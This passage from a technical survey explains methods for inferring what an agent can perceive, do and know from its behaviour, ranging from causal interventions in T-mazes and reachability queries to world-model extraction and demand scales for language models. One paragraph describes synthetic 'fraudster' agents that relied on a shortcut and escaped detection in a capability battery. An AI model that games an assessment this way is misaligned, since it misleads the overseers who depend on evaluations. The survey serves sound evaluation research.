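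Ramponi and colleagues cite policy space identification as an example of an outsider configuring the environment to make the agent reveal its abilities, but their own algorithms don't use it and assume that the agent can choose among all policies. This assumption could mislead an observer who predicts actions from rewards. On the grid with the goal halfway up the right edge, the observer would expect even an agent without a row sensor to turn towards the goal once it reached the last column, and might reject a good configuration after predicting a response that the agent can't give. Identifying the policy space first would avoid this mistake, although a limited agent's best response is harder to calculate. Their model also includes no penalty for changing the environment.

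### Inferring what the agent wants

In the preprint, Metelli and colleagues also suggest using policy space identification in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Some methods look for a reward under which the agent could not improve by adjusting its policy parameters. Metelli and colleagues point out that the inferred reward may depend on which parameters the observer assumes the agent can adjust.

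An observer who tries to infer a driver's reward could get it wrong by not knowing that the driver lacks a distance sensor. The driver may want very much to stay on the road, and would do better if it could adjust its steering to its distance from the edge. If the observer assumes the driver can make this adjustment, it will require a reward under which making it wouldn't help, and may conclude that the driver doesn't care about leaving the road. Knowing that the sensor is missing lets the observer drop this requirement.

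In the journal version, Metelli and colleagues also propose applying identification to several agents that learn at the same time, so that an agent can account for what its adversaries can do. The statistics would need some adapting, because each agent is part of the others' environment, and a record collected while they all learn does not come from one fixed policy.

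## Probing an agent whose inner form is unknown

The likelihood-ratio test needs a formula for the agent's policy, with parameters that the observer can hold at zero. For many agents, such as search programs or large networks with private weights, nobody can write down a useful formula. The observer can still change the environment and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, ask the agent to reach a particular state, or give it a goal and observe its first actions. Each of these options has led to a black-box method.

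### Changing one feature of the environment

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind use interventions to find out which features of its environment an agent responds to. They draw the interaction as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. At each step t there is a world state w, an observation o, the agent's memory m and an action a:

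w_t ~ P(w_t | w_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

o_t ~ P(o_t | w_t)

m_t ~ P(m_t | m_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t ~ P(a_t | m_t)

The world can affect an agent's action only through the agent's observations and the memory they leave. So if the observer changes one feature of the world, keeps everything else the same, and the agent's choices change, some information about that feature must have reached the agent, whatever form P(a | m) takes.

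A record of undisturbed behaviour doesn't support the same conclusion, because features of the world often vary together. Causal notation distinguishes observing a feature from setting it. P(T | R = left) is the distribution of T among runs in which R happened to be "left". P(T | do(R = left)) is the distribution of T when the observer sets R to "left", overriding whatever normally determines R and leaving every other mechanism unchanged.

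Déletang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lies at the left or right end, and the floor is grass or sand. They trained agent A only in mazes where grass meant the pill was on the left and sand meant it was on the right, and agent B in all four combinations of floor and pill position. (The paper's text pairs sand with left, but its results only make sense with the pairing used here.) They then used 1,000 runs to estimate how often each agent went to each end.

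| Probability of going | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left, when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, when the observer puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, when the observer puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, when the observer lays grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, when the observer lays sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

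In the first two rows, the agents look equally good at finding pills. In the next two, where the pill's position no longer depends on the floor, agent A finds the pill only about half the time.

The value 0.536 may suggest that agent A guesses, but it is an average over two very different cases. With T for the end the agent chooses, R for the pill's position and F for the floor, the two probabilities are

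P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

In the undisturbed mazes, a pill on the left always comes with grass, so the first sum has a single term, 0.996. In the second sum, each floor counts for about half:

0.536 = ½ · 0.996 + ½ · x

This gives x ≈ 0.08. With the pill on the left and sand on the floor, agent A therefore goes left only about 8% of the time and otherwise follows the floor to the empty end. (The same calculation for the right gives a value slightly below zero, so the two floors were probably not quite equally common in the sample.)

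The likelihood-ratio test would have the same problem in the undisturbed mazes, where pill and floor are interchangeable features. Changing the mazes separates the two features, and the observer can do this without a list of parameters.

However, unlike agents in the probing loop, the agents in these experiments don't relearn after an intervention, so agent A may be able to see the pill but have had no use for it. Agent B has the same network architecture and uses the pill, so the architecture doesn't prevent this. To find out whether agent A could learn to use the pill too, the observer would have to train it further in mazes where the floor and pill conflict.

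### Memory and other hidden dependencies

Interventions can also show whether an agent remembers. In another T-maze, a tile at the start indicates which end holds the reward. The agent sees only one tile in each direction and must cross a wide corridor before it can turn. An agent with internal memory and an agent without it both reach the correct end in at least 97% of undisturbed runs.

Déletang and colleagues suspected that the agent without memory walked along the wall on the side of the reward to keep track of which way to turn. To test this, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall shortly before the turn. The agent with memory still reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs. The agent without memory did so in 10.7% of runs when the reward was on the left and in 0.4% when it was on the right. An observer who had not intervened could easily have concluded that this agent had a memory.

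Two further cases concern what the agent responds to:

- A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key opens it. With the door closed, both agents fetch the key in 99.8% of runs. When the observer opens the door, agent A fetches the key in 51% of runs and agent B in 99.6%. Agent A therefore responds to the state of the door. Agent B, which trained only with closed doors, doesn't.
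- Two agents step left or right at the same moment, and one copies the other. Watching them leaves the probability that blue is the leader at 0.5. If the observer pushes red to the left and blue also goes left, the probability falls to 0.361, and if blue goes right it rises to 0.823. One push settles little, but if blue matched five pushes in a row, the probability would fall to about 0.05.

The method also finds gaps in what an agent can do. An agent trained with rewards only in the southern quarter of a room collects 98.6% of rewards there, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. An observer who saw only its 61% average would not know where it fails.

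It can be hard to think of the right intervention. The floor in the first maze is easy to notice, but an agent in a richer environment could rely on something no analyst would think to change. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the work is labour-intensive and they don't know how to automate it. They also give no confidence intervals, although with 1,000 runs the sampling error in a simple proportion is at most a few percentage points.

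An observer who can't rerun the agent has to rely on knowledge of similar agents. In one example, an unknown agent picks up a red reward once. Déletang and colleagues compare it with agents they trained to prefer red or green, and put the probability that it prefers red at 0.996, assuming it belongs to one of these two types.

### Asking the agent to reach a state

An observer may care more about what an agent can bring about than about which features it uses. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) distinguish an agent's actions from its capabilities. Their main example is a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The actions are keystrokes, which are the same for every player, while a capability, such as defeating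 Ganon, also depends on how well the agent plans.

The method describes each capability by a precondition and an effect, in terms a user would understand. For example, if Link is next to Ganon and Ganon is alive, Link can kill Ganon and empty Ganon's cell. The user supplies the vocabulary, which here consists of seven properties such as "has the key" and "is next to", and a rule for checking each property in the simulator.

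The method builds the descriptions as follows:

1. Give the agent random tasks and record the states it passes through.
2. Translate the states into the user's vocabulary and drop repetitions. Each remaining change from one state to the next becomes a candidate capability. Replace particular objects and cells with variables, so that the same feat in two places counts once.
3. For each capability and property, list three possible preconditions: the property must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter. List three possible effects in the same way: it becomes true, becomes false, or stays as it was.
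4. Take two of the three possibilities and find a starting state and a series of target states about which they disagree. Ask the agent whether it can get from each state to the next.
5. Discard any possibility that the answer contradicts, and repeat.

Verma and colleagues call the question in step 4 a state-reachability query. In their example, the observer wants to know whether Ganon must be alive or must be dead for Link to defeat him. The starting state has Ganon alive next to Link, and the target is the same state without Ganon. The agent reaches the target, so the observer rules out the possibility that Ganon must be dead.

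Two more queries, constructed here from the rules of the game, show how the method handles a precondition and an effect. Suppose that in the only recorded run, Link took the key, defeated Ganon and left. He had the key during both later steps, so neither step requires him to be without it. The run doesn't show whether leaving requires the key, or whether defeating Ganon would have given Link a key if he had lacked one.

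| | Does leaving require the key? | Does defeating Ganon provide the key? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Ganon dead, Link at the door, key on the floor | Ganon alive next to Link, key on the floor |
| Target state | Link has left, key still on the floor | Ganon dead, Link without the key, key still on the floor |
| If yes | Target out of reach | Target out of reach |
| If no | Target within reach | Target within reach |
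| Agent's result | Fails | Succeeds |
| Conclusion | Leaving requires the key | Defeating Ganon leaves the key where it was |

The key has to stay on the floor in the first target because the agent may take any route. If the target required only that Link had left, the agent could fetch the key on the way and succeed, and the observer would wrongly conclude that leaving doesn't require the key.

Working on one property at a time keeps the problem manageable. With six capabilities and seven properties, there are 84 places where a property could appear, counting preconditions and effects separately. Three possibilities for each make about 10⁴⁰ complete descriptions, but the observer has to discard only two possibilities per place, or 168 in all. (The real number is higher, because a property such as "is at" can apply to several objects.)

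### What the learned descriptions guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove three results for deterministic environments that the agent observes fully and that don't change over time. The description always agrees with the recorded runs. It is also realizable, meaning that whenever a capability's precondition holds, the agent has some sequence of actions that produces the effect. If every possible change has some chance of appearing in the random tasks, the probability of finding every capability that the vocabulary can express approaches 1 as the number of runs grows.

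The method depends heavily on two assumptions. The vocabulary must be rich enough to express a deterministic description of what the agent can do, and the agent must be able to move between any two states that the vocabulary doesn't distinguish. The Zelda vocabulary leaves out the direction Link is facing, which is fine if he can turn around. But suppose Link needed arrows to defeat Ganon and couldn't replace them, and the vocabulary didn't mention arrows. States with and without arrows would then look the same to the user, and a description learned from runs where Link had arrows would wrongly imply that he could defeat Ganon without them.

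The tests cover four simple video games: the Zelda game, one about cooking pasta in the right order, one about pushing blocks into holes to clear a path, and one about assembling a snowman. Some agents search for a route with A*, a standard search algorithm, and others follow hand-written policies. Both kinds need more queries on larger grids. The policy agents nearly always need more queries than the A* agents, but they answer each one faster because they don't have to search.

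Verma and colleagues explain that many queries fail on policy agents because the requested states don't lie along the routes their policies take. When a search agent fails after searching every possibility, its failure shows that no route exists. But when a policy agent fails, the observer can't tell from the answer whether no route exists or the policy just goes somewhere else.

The experiments measure the number of queries and the time per query; only the proofs address whether the descriptions are correct. A separate study tested whether people find the descriptions useful. Participants saw two pictures of the Zelda game and had to choose the sequence of steps that would lead from one to the other. The 43 who worked with capabilities answered all five questions faster than the 41 who worked with keystrokes, and gave more correct answers. Part of the advantage may come from the format,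 since each capability covers several keystrokes and the two groups chose from different options.

### Actions with uncertain outcomes

A robot trying to pick up a can may drop it, so a single failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the approach to such cases. In its example, a café robot can pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery is charged and it is at the item's location. It then succeeds with probability 0.7 and loses its charge with probability 0.2; otherwise nothing changes.

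A query now contains a starting state, a policy for the robot to follow, a stopping condition, a limit on the number of steps and a number of repetitions. For example, the observer might ask the robot to try 20 times to carry any item on the table to the dishwasher. The method first identifies the preconditions and possible outcomes, again by discarding one of three possibilities at a time. It then estimates each outcome's probability by its observed frequency.

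The number of repetitions matters most for rare outcomes. An observer needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the robot lose its charge at least once. If this happened in only 1% of attempts, the observer would need 299.

Verma and colleagues identify conditions under which the process converges to the correct model, and report that it needs fewer samples than earlier methods. But this version requires more at the start than the 2021 method, because the agent has to name its capabilities and accept instructions that use those names. The observer therefore learns what each named capability does but doesn't discover unnamed ones.

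More recent work uses language models to do part of the observer's job. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could work out the rules behind black-box programs, formal languages and equations. The models did better when they could choose inputs and see the outputs than when they only received examples. None of these black boxes was an agent, but the result supports letting an automated observer choose its own experiments.

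*ATLAS* (2026) combines a language model with automata learning, which builds a diagram of states and transitions from recorded sequences. The language model translates the raw record into more abstract terms, whereas Verma and colleagues relied on the user's vocabulary for this. The case study applies the method to agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses. Other language models could use the recovered models for planning. These models are built from recorded runs, so they describe what the agents did. Finding out what else the agents could have done would require further experiments.

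### Inferring what the agent knows about its environment

An agent that accepts goals can also reveal what it has learned about the consequences of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent's choices contain an approximate model of its environment, and show how to extract it without access to the agent's internals.

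Suppose the observer wants to estimate p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The method gives the agent a composite goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- Take action a first. Then go to s and try the transition N times, returning to s after each attempt, and end up in s′ at most k times.
- Take some other action b first. Then make the same N attempts, and end up in s′ more than k times.

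The agent has to commit with its first action. If it expects few successes, it should choose a, and if it expects many, it should choose b. The observer repeats the question for different values of k and looks for the value k* at which the agent switches from b to a. Dividing k* by N gives an estimate of p.

With p = 0.3 and N = 10, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action | Actions open to an agent with f = 0.5 |
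| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | b | b |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | b | b |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | b | a or b |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | a | a or b |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | a | a |

An optimal agent switches at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. The last column is for an agent with a failure rate f (δ in the paper) of up to 0.5, meaning that its chance of achieving any goal in the class is at least 1 − f times the best possible chance. Such an agent may switch at any point from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

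### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues define the depth of a goal as the number of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order. N attempts correspond to a depth of 2N + 1, and an agent with failure rate f on goals up to that depth guarantees

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − f)) )

Here p̂ is the estimate. For p = 0.3, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes 84 attempts with an optimal agent, 168 if f is 0.5, and 840 if f is 0.9. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible can therefore still reveal an accurate model, if it maintains that performance on goals with 1,681 subgoals. When f is small and N is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as f/√N + 1/N.

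The bound is much less informative about rare events. If p is 0.01, N is 100 and f is 0.5, the error can be as large as 0.014, which is larger than p. An agent can therefore meet this standard of competence without having learned that such an event is possible.

To use the bound, the observer needs to know f, the agent's failure rate relative to an optimal agent. Calculating the optimal agent's chances of success normally requires the model the observer wants to recover. Although the paper doesn't mention it, the observer can instead use the agent's own success rate to put an upper limit on f. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so an agent that achieves a goal with probability q has a failure rate of at most 1 − q on that goal. Near the switching point, even an optimal agent succeeds only about half the time, so this method can only show that f is at most about 0.5, which makes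 the bound looser by a factor of about 1.4. Measuring q requires the agent to carry out the goals, whereas the extraction itself uses only first actions.

The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it fully, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It shows only that the policy contains the information, not what form the information takes. The agent might have a model that it consults when planning, or the information might be spread across its responses to different goals.

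### Agents that plan only one step ahead

The result doesn't extend to myopic agents, whose goals must all be met in the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer any limits on the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

A myopic agent only needs to know which action gives it the best chance of reaching the target. It makes the same choice whether its two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.03 and 0.02. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal and the probabilities can take any value. The longer goals avoid this problem because they make the agent compare different numbers of successes for the same action.

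### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
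| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience reduces the error at every depth, but making goals deeper than 50 reduces it very little. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. If each of the five outcomes has probability 0.2, frequencies from 100 trials are off by about 0.032 on average, which is almost exactly the error in the table. The same calculation gives 0.071 for 2,000 steps. The method therefore seems to recover nearly everything these agents have learned.

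All of the agents failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. But these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, which makes them an easy case. The experiment shows that the method can extract a model known to be there, but it doesn't test agents that learned without an explicit model, for which the theorem is more surprising.

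An observer who knows the environment can use the method to look for gaps in the agent's knowledge. For example, if an agent's choices in the discrete grid world implied that moves always succeed, the observer would know that the agent had not learned about the occasional random moves there. Richens and colleagues show that their bound also applies to the agent's own beliefs, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to them.

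### What the observer needs and what it costs

| | Déletang and colleagues | Verma and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The observer needs | A simulator in which single features can change, and an idea of which features matter | A simulator that can start in any chosen state, a vocabulary, and an agent that tries to reach requested states | A list of states and actions, and an agent that pursues long composite goals competently |
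| The result | How strongly the agent's choices depend on a feature | Preconditions and effects of each capability | Estimated transition probabilities |
| The main cost | An analyst's time for each hypothesis, and about 1,000 runs to test it | A growing number of queries, each of which may require a long search | Thousands of goals, with one action as the answer to each |

The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. By halving the range each time, the observer can find the switching point among 100 attempts in about seven questions, so recovering the whole model takes about 14,000. That is practical for a program that answers instantly, but not for a human driver. An analyst with one good hypothesis could test the driver in far fewer trials.

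The methods also handle a missing sense differently. When the agent without a row sensor reaches the last column of the grid with the goal halfway up the right edge, the observer can move the goal from above the agent to below it. The agent's next move stays the same, which shows that it doesn't respond to where the goal lies relative to its row. Reachability queries would show which cells the agent can reach the goal from, and the learned description would list those cells but not the reason. The world-model method would probably fail on this agent, because its composite goals require returning to a particular cell and repeating an action there, which an agent that can't tell rows apart may not be able to do.

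## Estimating how much of an ability an agent has

An agent on the grid may perceive its row but often misjudge it by one. With a long enough record, the likelihood-ratio test would detect a row sensor both in this agent and in one that never misjudges its row. The size of the fitted weight doesn't show how good the sensor is, because even an agent that perceives its row perfectly gives it a small weight if the row hardly matters. To measure the quality of a sense or skill, the observer has to vary how much of it the task demands and find where the agent starts to fail.

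A logistic curve is the usual way to describe this:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − d)))

Here d is the demand, a is the ability and k sets how abruptly success turns into failure. The ability is the demand at which the agent succeeds half the time, so the two have the same units. For example, an agent with an ability of 20 metres and a k of 0.2 per metre gets 88% of the rewards that are 10 metres away and 12% of those 30 metres away.

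The curve describes performance on the whole task, though. An agent may fail to reach a distant reward because it can't see that far, steers badly or doesn't find the trip worthwhile. To separate these causes, the observer needs a model of how each one affects behaviour.

### Poor eyesight, unsteady hands and the cost of moving

Psychologists traditionally measure perception with hundreds of separate judgements, such as which of two stimuli was further to the left. In continuous psychophysics, a person follows a moving target with a cursor instead. This produces data much faster, but the cursor's errors reflect the person's hand movements as well as their eyesight. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, Straub and Rothkopf (2022) assume that people track the target as well as their limitations allow, and infer those limitations from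 their movements.

A simplified version of their model has four parts:

target: x_t = x_{t−1} + q · noise

observation: y_t = x_t + σ · noise

cursor: p_t = p_{t−1} + u_t + σ_m · noise

total cost: Σ_t [ (x_t − p_t)² + c · u_t² ]

The person's perceptual uncertainty is σ, their action variability is σ_m, and c is the cost of effort. The best strategy is to keep a running estimate x̂ of the target's position and move the cursor part of the way towards it:

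x̂_t = x̂_{t−1} + K(y_t − x̂_{t−1})

u_t = L(x̂_t − p_{t−1})

Poor eyesight lowers K, because a person who can't trust a single observation averages over many. A high effort cost lowers L. Both make the cursor lag behind the target, so you can't identify the cause from the lag alone. Suppose one person has a σ six times the target's typical step q and an effort cost of zero, while another sees perfectly but has an effort cost of 36. The first has K = 0.15 and L = 1, and the second has K = 1 and L = 0.15, so both cursors close 15% of the gap at each step.

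The two people differ in the random part of their movement. The first person's misperceptions push the cursor by about 0.9 target steps at a time, while the second person's cursor moves smoothly. Unsteady hands produce a different pattern from misperception. If moving takes little effort, a person who sees the cursor slip corrects it at the next step, whereas a misjudgement of the target's position takes several steps to fade.

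Straub and Rothkopf compare four models of increasing generality. The simplest includes only perception, so it can attribute a lag only to poor eyesight. The other three add, in turn, variability in action, a penalty for effort, and mistaken beliefs about how the target moves. In simulations with the most general model, two minutes of tracking gave 95% intervals for σ that ran, on average, from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. A forced-choice experiment with 800 trials, which takes about 20 minutes, gives an interval from 0.6 to 1.6 for the corresponding quantity. However, the simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the tracking result is a best case.

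The main test on real data uses three people who tracked blurred blobs of six widths and also made forced-choice judgements about the same blobs. Straub and Rothkopf fitted a separate σ for each width and assumed effort cost and action variability stayed the same. The estimates correlated strongly with the forced-choice ones (above 0.88 for each person), but were much larger. At the five higher contrasts, the full model's σ was on average 2.39 times the forced-choice value, and the perception-only model's was 3.46 times. At the lowest contrast, the factors were 4.40 and 5.87.

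The original article gave 1.20 and 1.73 for the higher contrasts. Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explain in *Correction* that their code had multiplied by √2 where it should have divided. They consider their conclusions qualitatively unchanged, and the full model still comes closer to the forced-choice results. But tracking could nearly replace forced-choice testing only if it overestimated by 20% rather than 139%. It seems better suited to comparing a person's eyesight across conditions than to measuring its absolute level.

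One explanation Straub and Rothkopf offer for the result at the lowest contrast is that people may give up tracking a faint target even though they can still see it. Their reluctance to make an effort would then differ between contrasts, and some of that reluctance would appear in the model's estimates as poor eyesight.

The full model also reproduced the timing of the cursor's responses better than the perception-only model, with a correlation of 0.86 rather than 0.61 between predicted and observed response patterns. Two of the three people moved as if the target had a persistent velocity, which it didn't. An observer who assumed that people knew how the target moved could mistake this false belief for a limit on perception or action. *Continuous psychophysics for two-variable experiments* notes that the method has so far dealt with only one stimulus variable at a time.

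### Unsteady throws and badly chosen targets

Measuring the precision of an action is easy if the observer knows what the agent was aiming at. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (2023) contains the results of 2,461 throws by 16 professionals at the treble 17, a bed about 8 mm deep and 32 mm wide. The players hit it 33.5% of the time. About 36% of the darts landed somewhere in the treble ring, and 5.6% landed in the numbers on either side. If the players aimed at the centre of the bed and their errors were normally distributed, the last two figures imply a standard deviation of between 8 and 9 mm along both the depth and the width of the bed.

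If the target is unknown, a low score may come from a poor choice of target rather than an unsteady arm. Suppose a board has a 2 cm strip worth 10 points and, some distance away, a 12 cm strip worth 4. The table gives the average score for each choice.

| Standard deviation of the throws | Aiming at the narrow strip | Aiming at the wide strip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 cm | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 cm | 2.6 | 3.8 |

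A darts player who averages about 4 points may be precise but choose targets badly, or be imprecise but choose them well. An observer can tell which from where the darts land, because a precise player's darts cluster much more tightly. The score can also help if the observer varies the board, since the precise player's bad choices may lose more points on a different layout.

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera call this problem execution-skill estimation. One way to solve it is to estimate precision and choice together:

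P(landing at x) = Σ_z P(aim at z | σ, λ) · N(x; z, σ²)

P(aim at z | σ, λ) ∝ exp( λ · expected score for aiming at z )

Here N is the normal density and λ measures how reliably the agent picks good targets. When λ is zero, all targets are equally likely, and when it is large, the agent nearly always picks the best target for its own level of precision.

*Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) tests estimators in simulated darts, where each agent's true skill is known. The values are arranged differently on each board, so the agent has to keep choosing new targets. Three parameters describe its precision: the spread in each direction and the correlation between the two errors. The estimator gives weights to many candidate settings of these parameters and reports the weighted average.

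An average can mislead when two quite different explanations remain plausible. In the example above, an observer who had only the scores might give equal weight to standard deviations of 1 cm and 3 cm, and the average of 2 cm would describe neither player. Reporting the full range of plausible values would be safer until the observer has seen enough throws.

### Combining results from different tasks

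Many tasks require several abilities at once, so one failure doesn't show which ability was lacking. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) infers the levels of several abilities from an agent's successes and failures across tasks with different demands. The method starts with a measurement layout, a handwritten model of how each feature of a task interacts with each ability. Bayesian inference then finds the ability levels that best explain the agent's results, without needing data on other agents.

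Consider an agent that has to see a reward and walk to it. Let n be its navigation ability and v its visual ability, and let each task have a distance demand d and a smallness demand s:

P(success) = g(n − d) · g(v − s), where g(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Because the terms are multiplied, strong navigation can't make up for weak vision. Suppose the observer is considering three profiles: an agent with weak navigation (n = 3, v = 7), one with weak vision (n = 7, v = 3), and one that is middling at both (n = v = 4.3). The demands are 1 for a near or large reward and 5 for a far or small one.

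| Reward | Weak navigator | Weak vision | Middling at both | Observed successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far and small | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 in 10 |
| Far and large | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1 in 10 |
| Near and small | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 8 in 10 |

The results for the far, small rewards show that something is wrong but fit all three profiles equally well. If the profiles start out equally likely, adding the results for the far, large rewards raises the probability of the weak navigator to 0.79 and nearly rules out weak vision. Adding the results for the near, small rewards raises the weak navigator's probability to 0.998. In a real application, the observer would consider a continuous range of ability levels rather than three profiles.

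The answer depends on the assumption that the abilities multiply. If the observer had instead used g(n + v − d − s), which lets strengths offset weaknesses, large rewards far away and small rewards nearby would have had the same total demand of 6. The model would have predicted equal success on both, whatever the agent's abilities, so the observer could not have explained the results.

### Agents with unknown and known profiles

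Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated three-dimensional arena. They used 69 simple tasks and a model like the one above, with additional terms for a preference for left or right and for random failures. Two agents with similar success rates got very different profiles:

| Agent | Success rate | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) |
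| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| daydayup | 52% | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.74 ± 0.46 |
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 |

The uncertainties are large enough that the contrast could be partly due to chance. But for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the model predicted results on held-out tasks better than the agent's overall success rate did.

Anyone reusing the model should check the formula for vision. As printed, it is g(v − s), with v and s both between 0 and 1.9, so the predicted chance of success can't exceed about 0.87. Yet several agents succeeded in 99% of the tasks. The original program probably includes a scaling factor that makes the curve steeper.

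Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition agents, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 synthetic agents and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks from a battery for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. A second team, which didn't know the agents' abilities, built the measurement layout and tried to infer them from the results. It described about 75% of the agents correctly, and was particularly accurate for agents that had object permanence but one specific weakness, such as trouble with ramps.

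The numerical estimates were less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.28 for object permanence, 0.38 for ramps and 0.15 for memory. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if the true levels were spread evenly over the scale. For the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout, the error for object permanence fell to 0.13, but the error for vision rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

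Most of the worst mistakes came from features that the second team left out of its layout. One agent showed object permanence only in tasks where the reward fell behind one of several cup-like screens. The layout didn't include the type of task, so the model described the agent as lacking object permanence and having trouble with platforms, which appear in all the other object-permanence tasks. Another agent usually failed when a screen was bright green. The layout didn't include colour, and the model described the agent as slightly weak with lava.

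Two "fraudster" agents escaped detection for a different reason. They went to where they had last seen the reward, which worked everywhere except in tasks based on experiments with chicks, where it led into lava. The battery contained only 36 of these tasks that required object permanence, and failures on them counted the same as any others in the model, so the agents' successes elsewhere outweighed them. An observer who suspected the trick could have run more of these tasks, much as the interventions in the previous section test one hypothesis at a time.

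### Scales for language models

Building a layout by hand takes expert knowledge of every task, which is impractical for language models that answer questions on almost any subject. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 18 general scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and spatial reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how much time it takes. Rubrics define demand levels from 0 to 5 and above, and the language model GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

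To measure a model's ability on one scale, the observer leaves out questions that demand more on any other scale and groups the rest by how much they demand on this one. The observer then fits a logistic curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. In their preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use the language model Llama-3.1-405B as an example. It answered 62% of the questions selected for natural science correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If the hardest questions appeared 500 times each, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the fit uses the success rate at each level.

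The scales help explain why benchmarks that supposedly test the same thing give different results. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scores 90.5% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where a typical question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. But it scores only 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5.

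### Predicting success on new questions

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared the program with a predictor that used the words of the question and with a language model fine-tuned on the full text.

The measure is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

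| | Demand levels | Word-based predictor | Fine-tuned language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the demand-based predictor scored 0.75, and the other two fell much further. The demand levels therefore help mainly when the new questions differ from the old ones. Accuracy dropped most, by 0.05 to 0.11, for models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in the battery, which contains few very hard questions and lacks many combinations of demands.

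These results support the demand levels more directly than the ability estimates. The predictor learns from thousands of the model's answers how the demands relate to success, and it doesn't use the 18 abilities. An observer with only the ability profile would need a simpler rule, such as comparing each ability with the corresponding demand.

### How the choice of demands can mislead

Zhou and colleagues describe ability as a property of the model that doesn't depend on the selection of questions. That holds if the observer changes only the number of questions at each level, but not if the mix of questions within a level changes. Suppose a model can meet each of three level-4 demands 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will succeed on about half the questions that make all three demands at once (0.8³ = 0.51). If most level-4 questions are of this kind, the model's estimated ability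 will be about 4 on all three scales, although it would succeed on 80% of questions that made only one of the demands.

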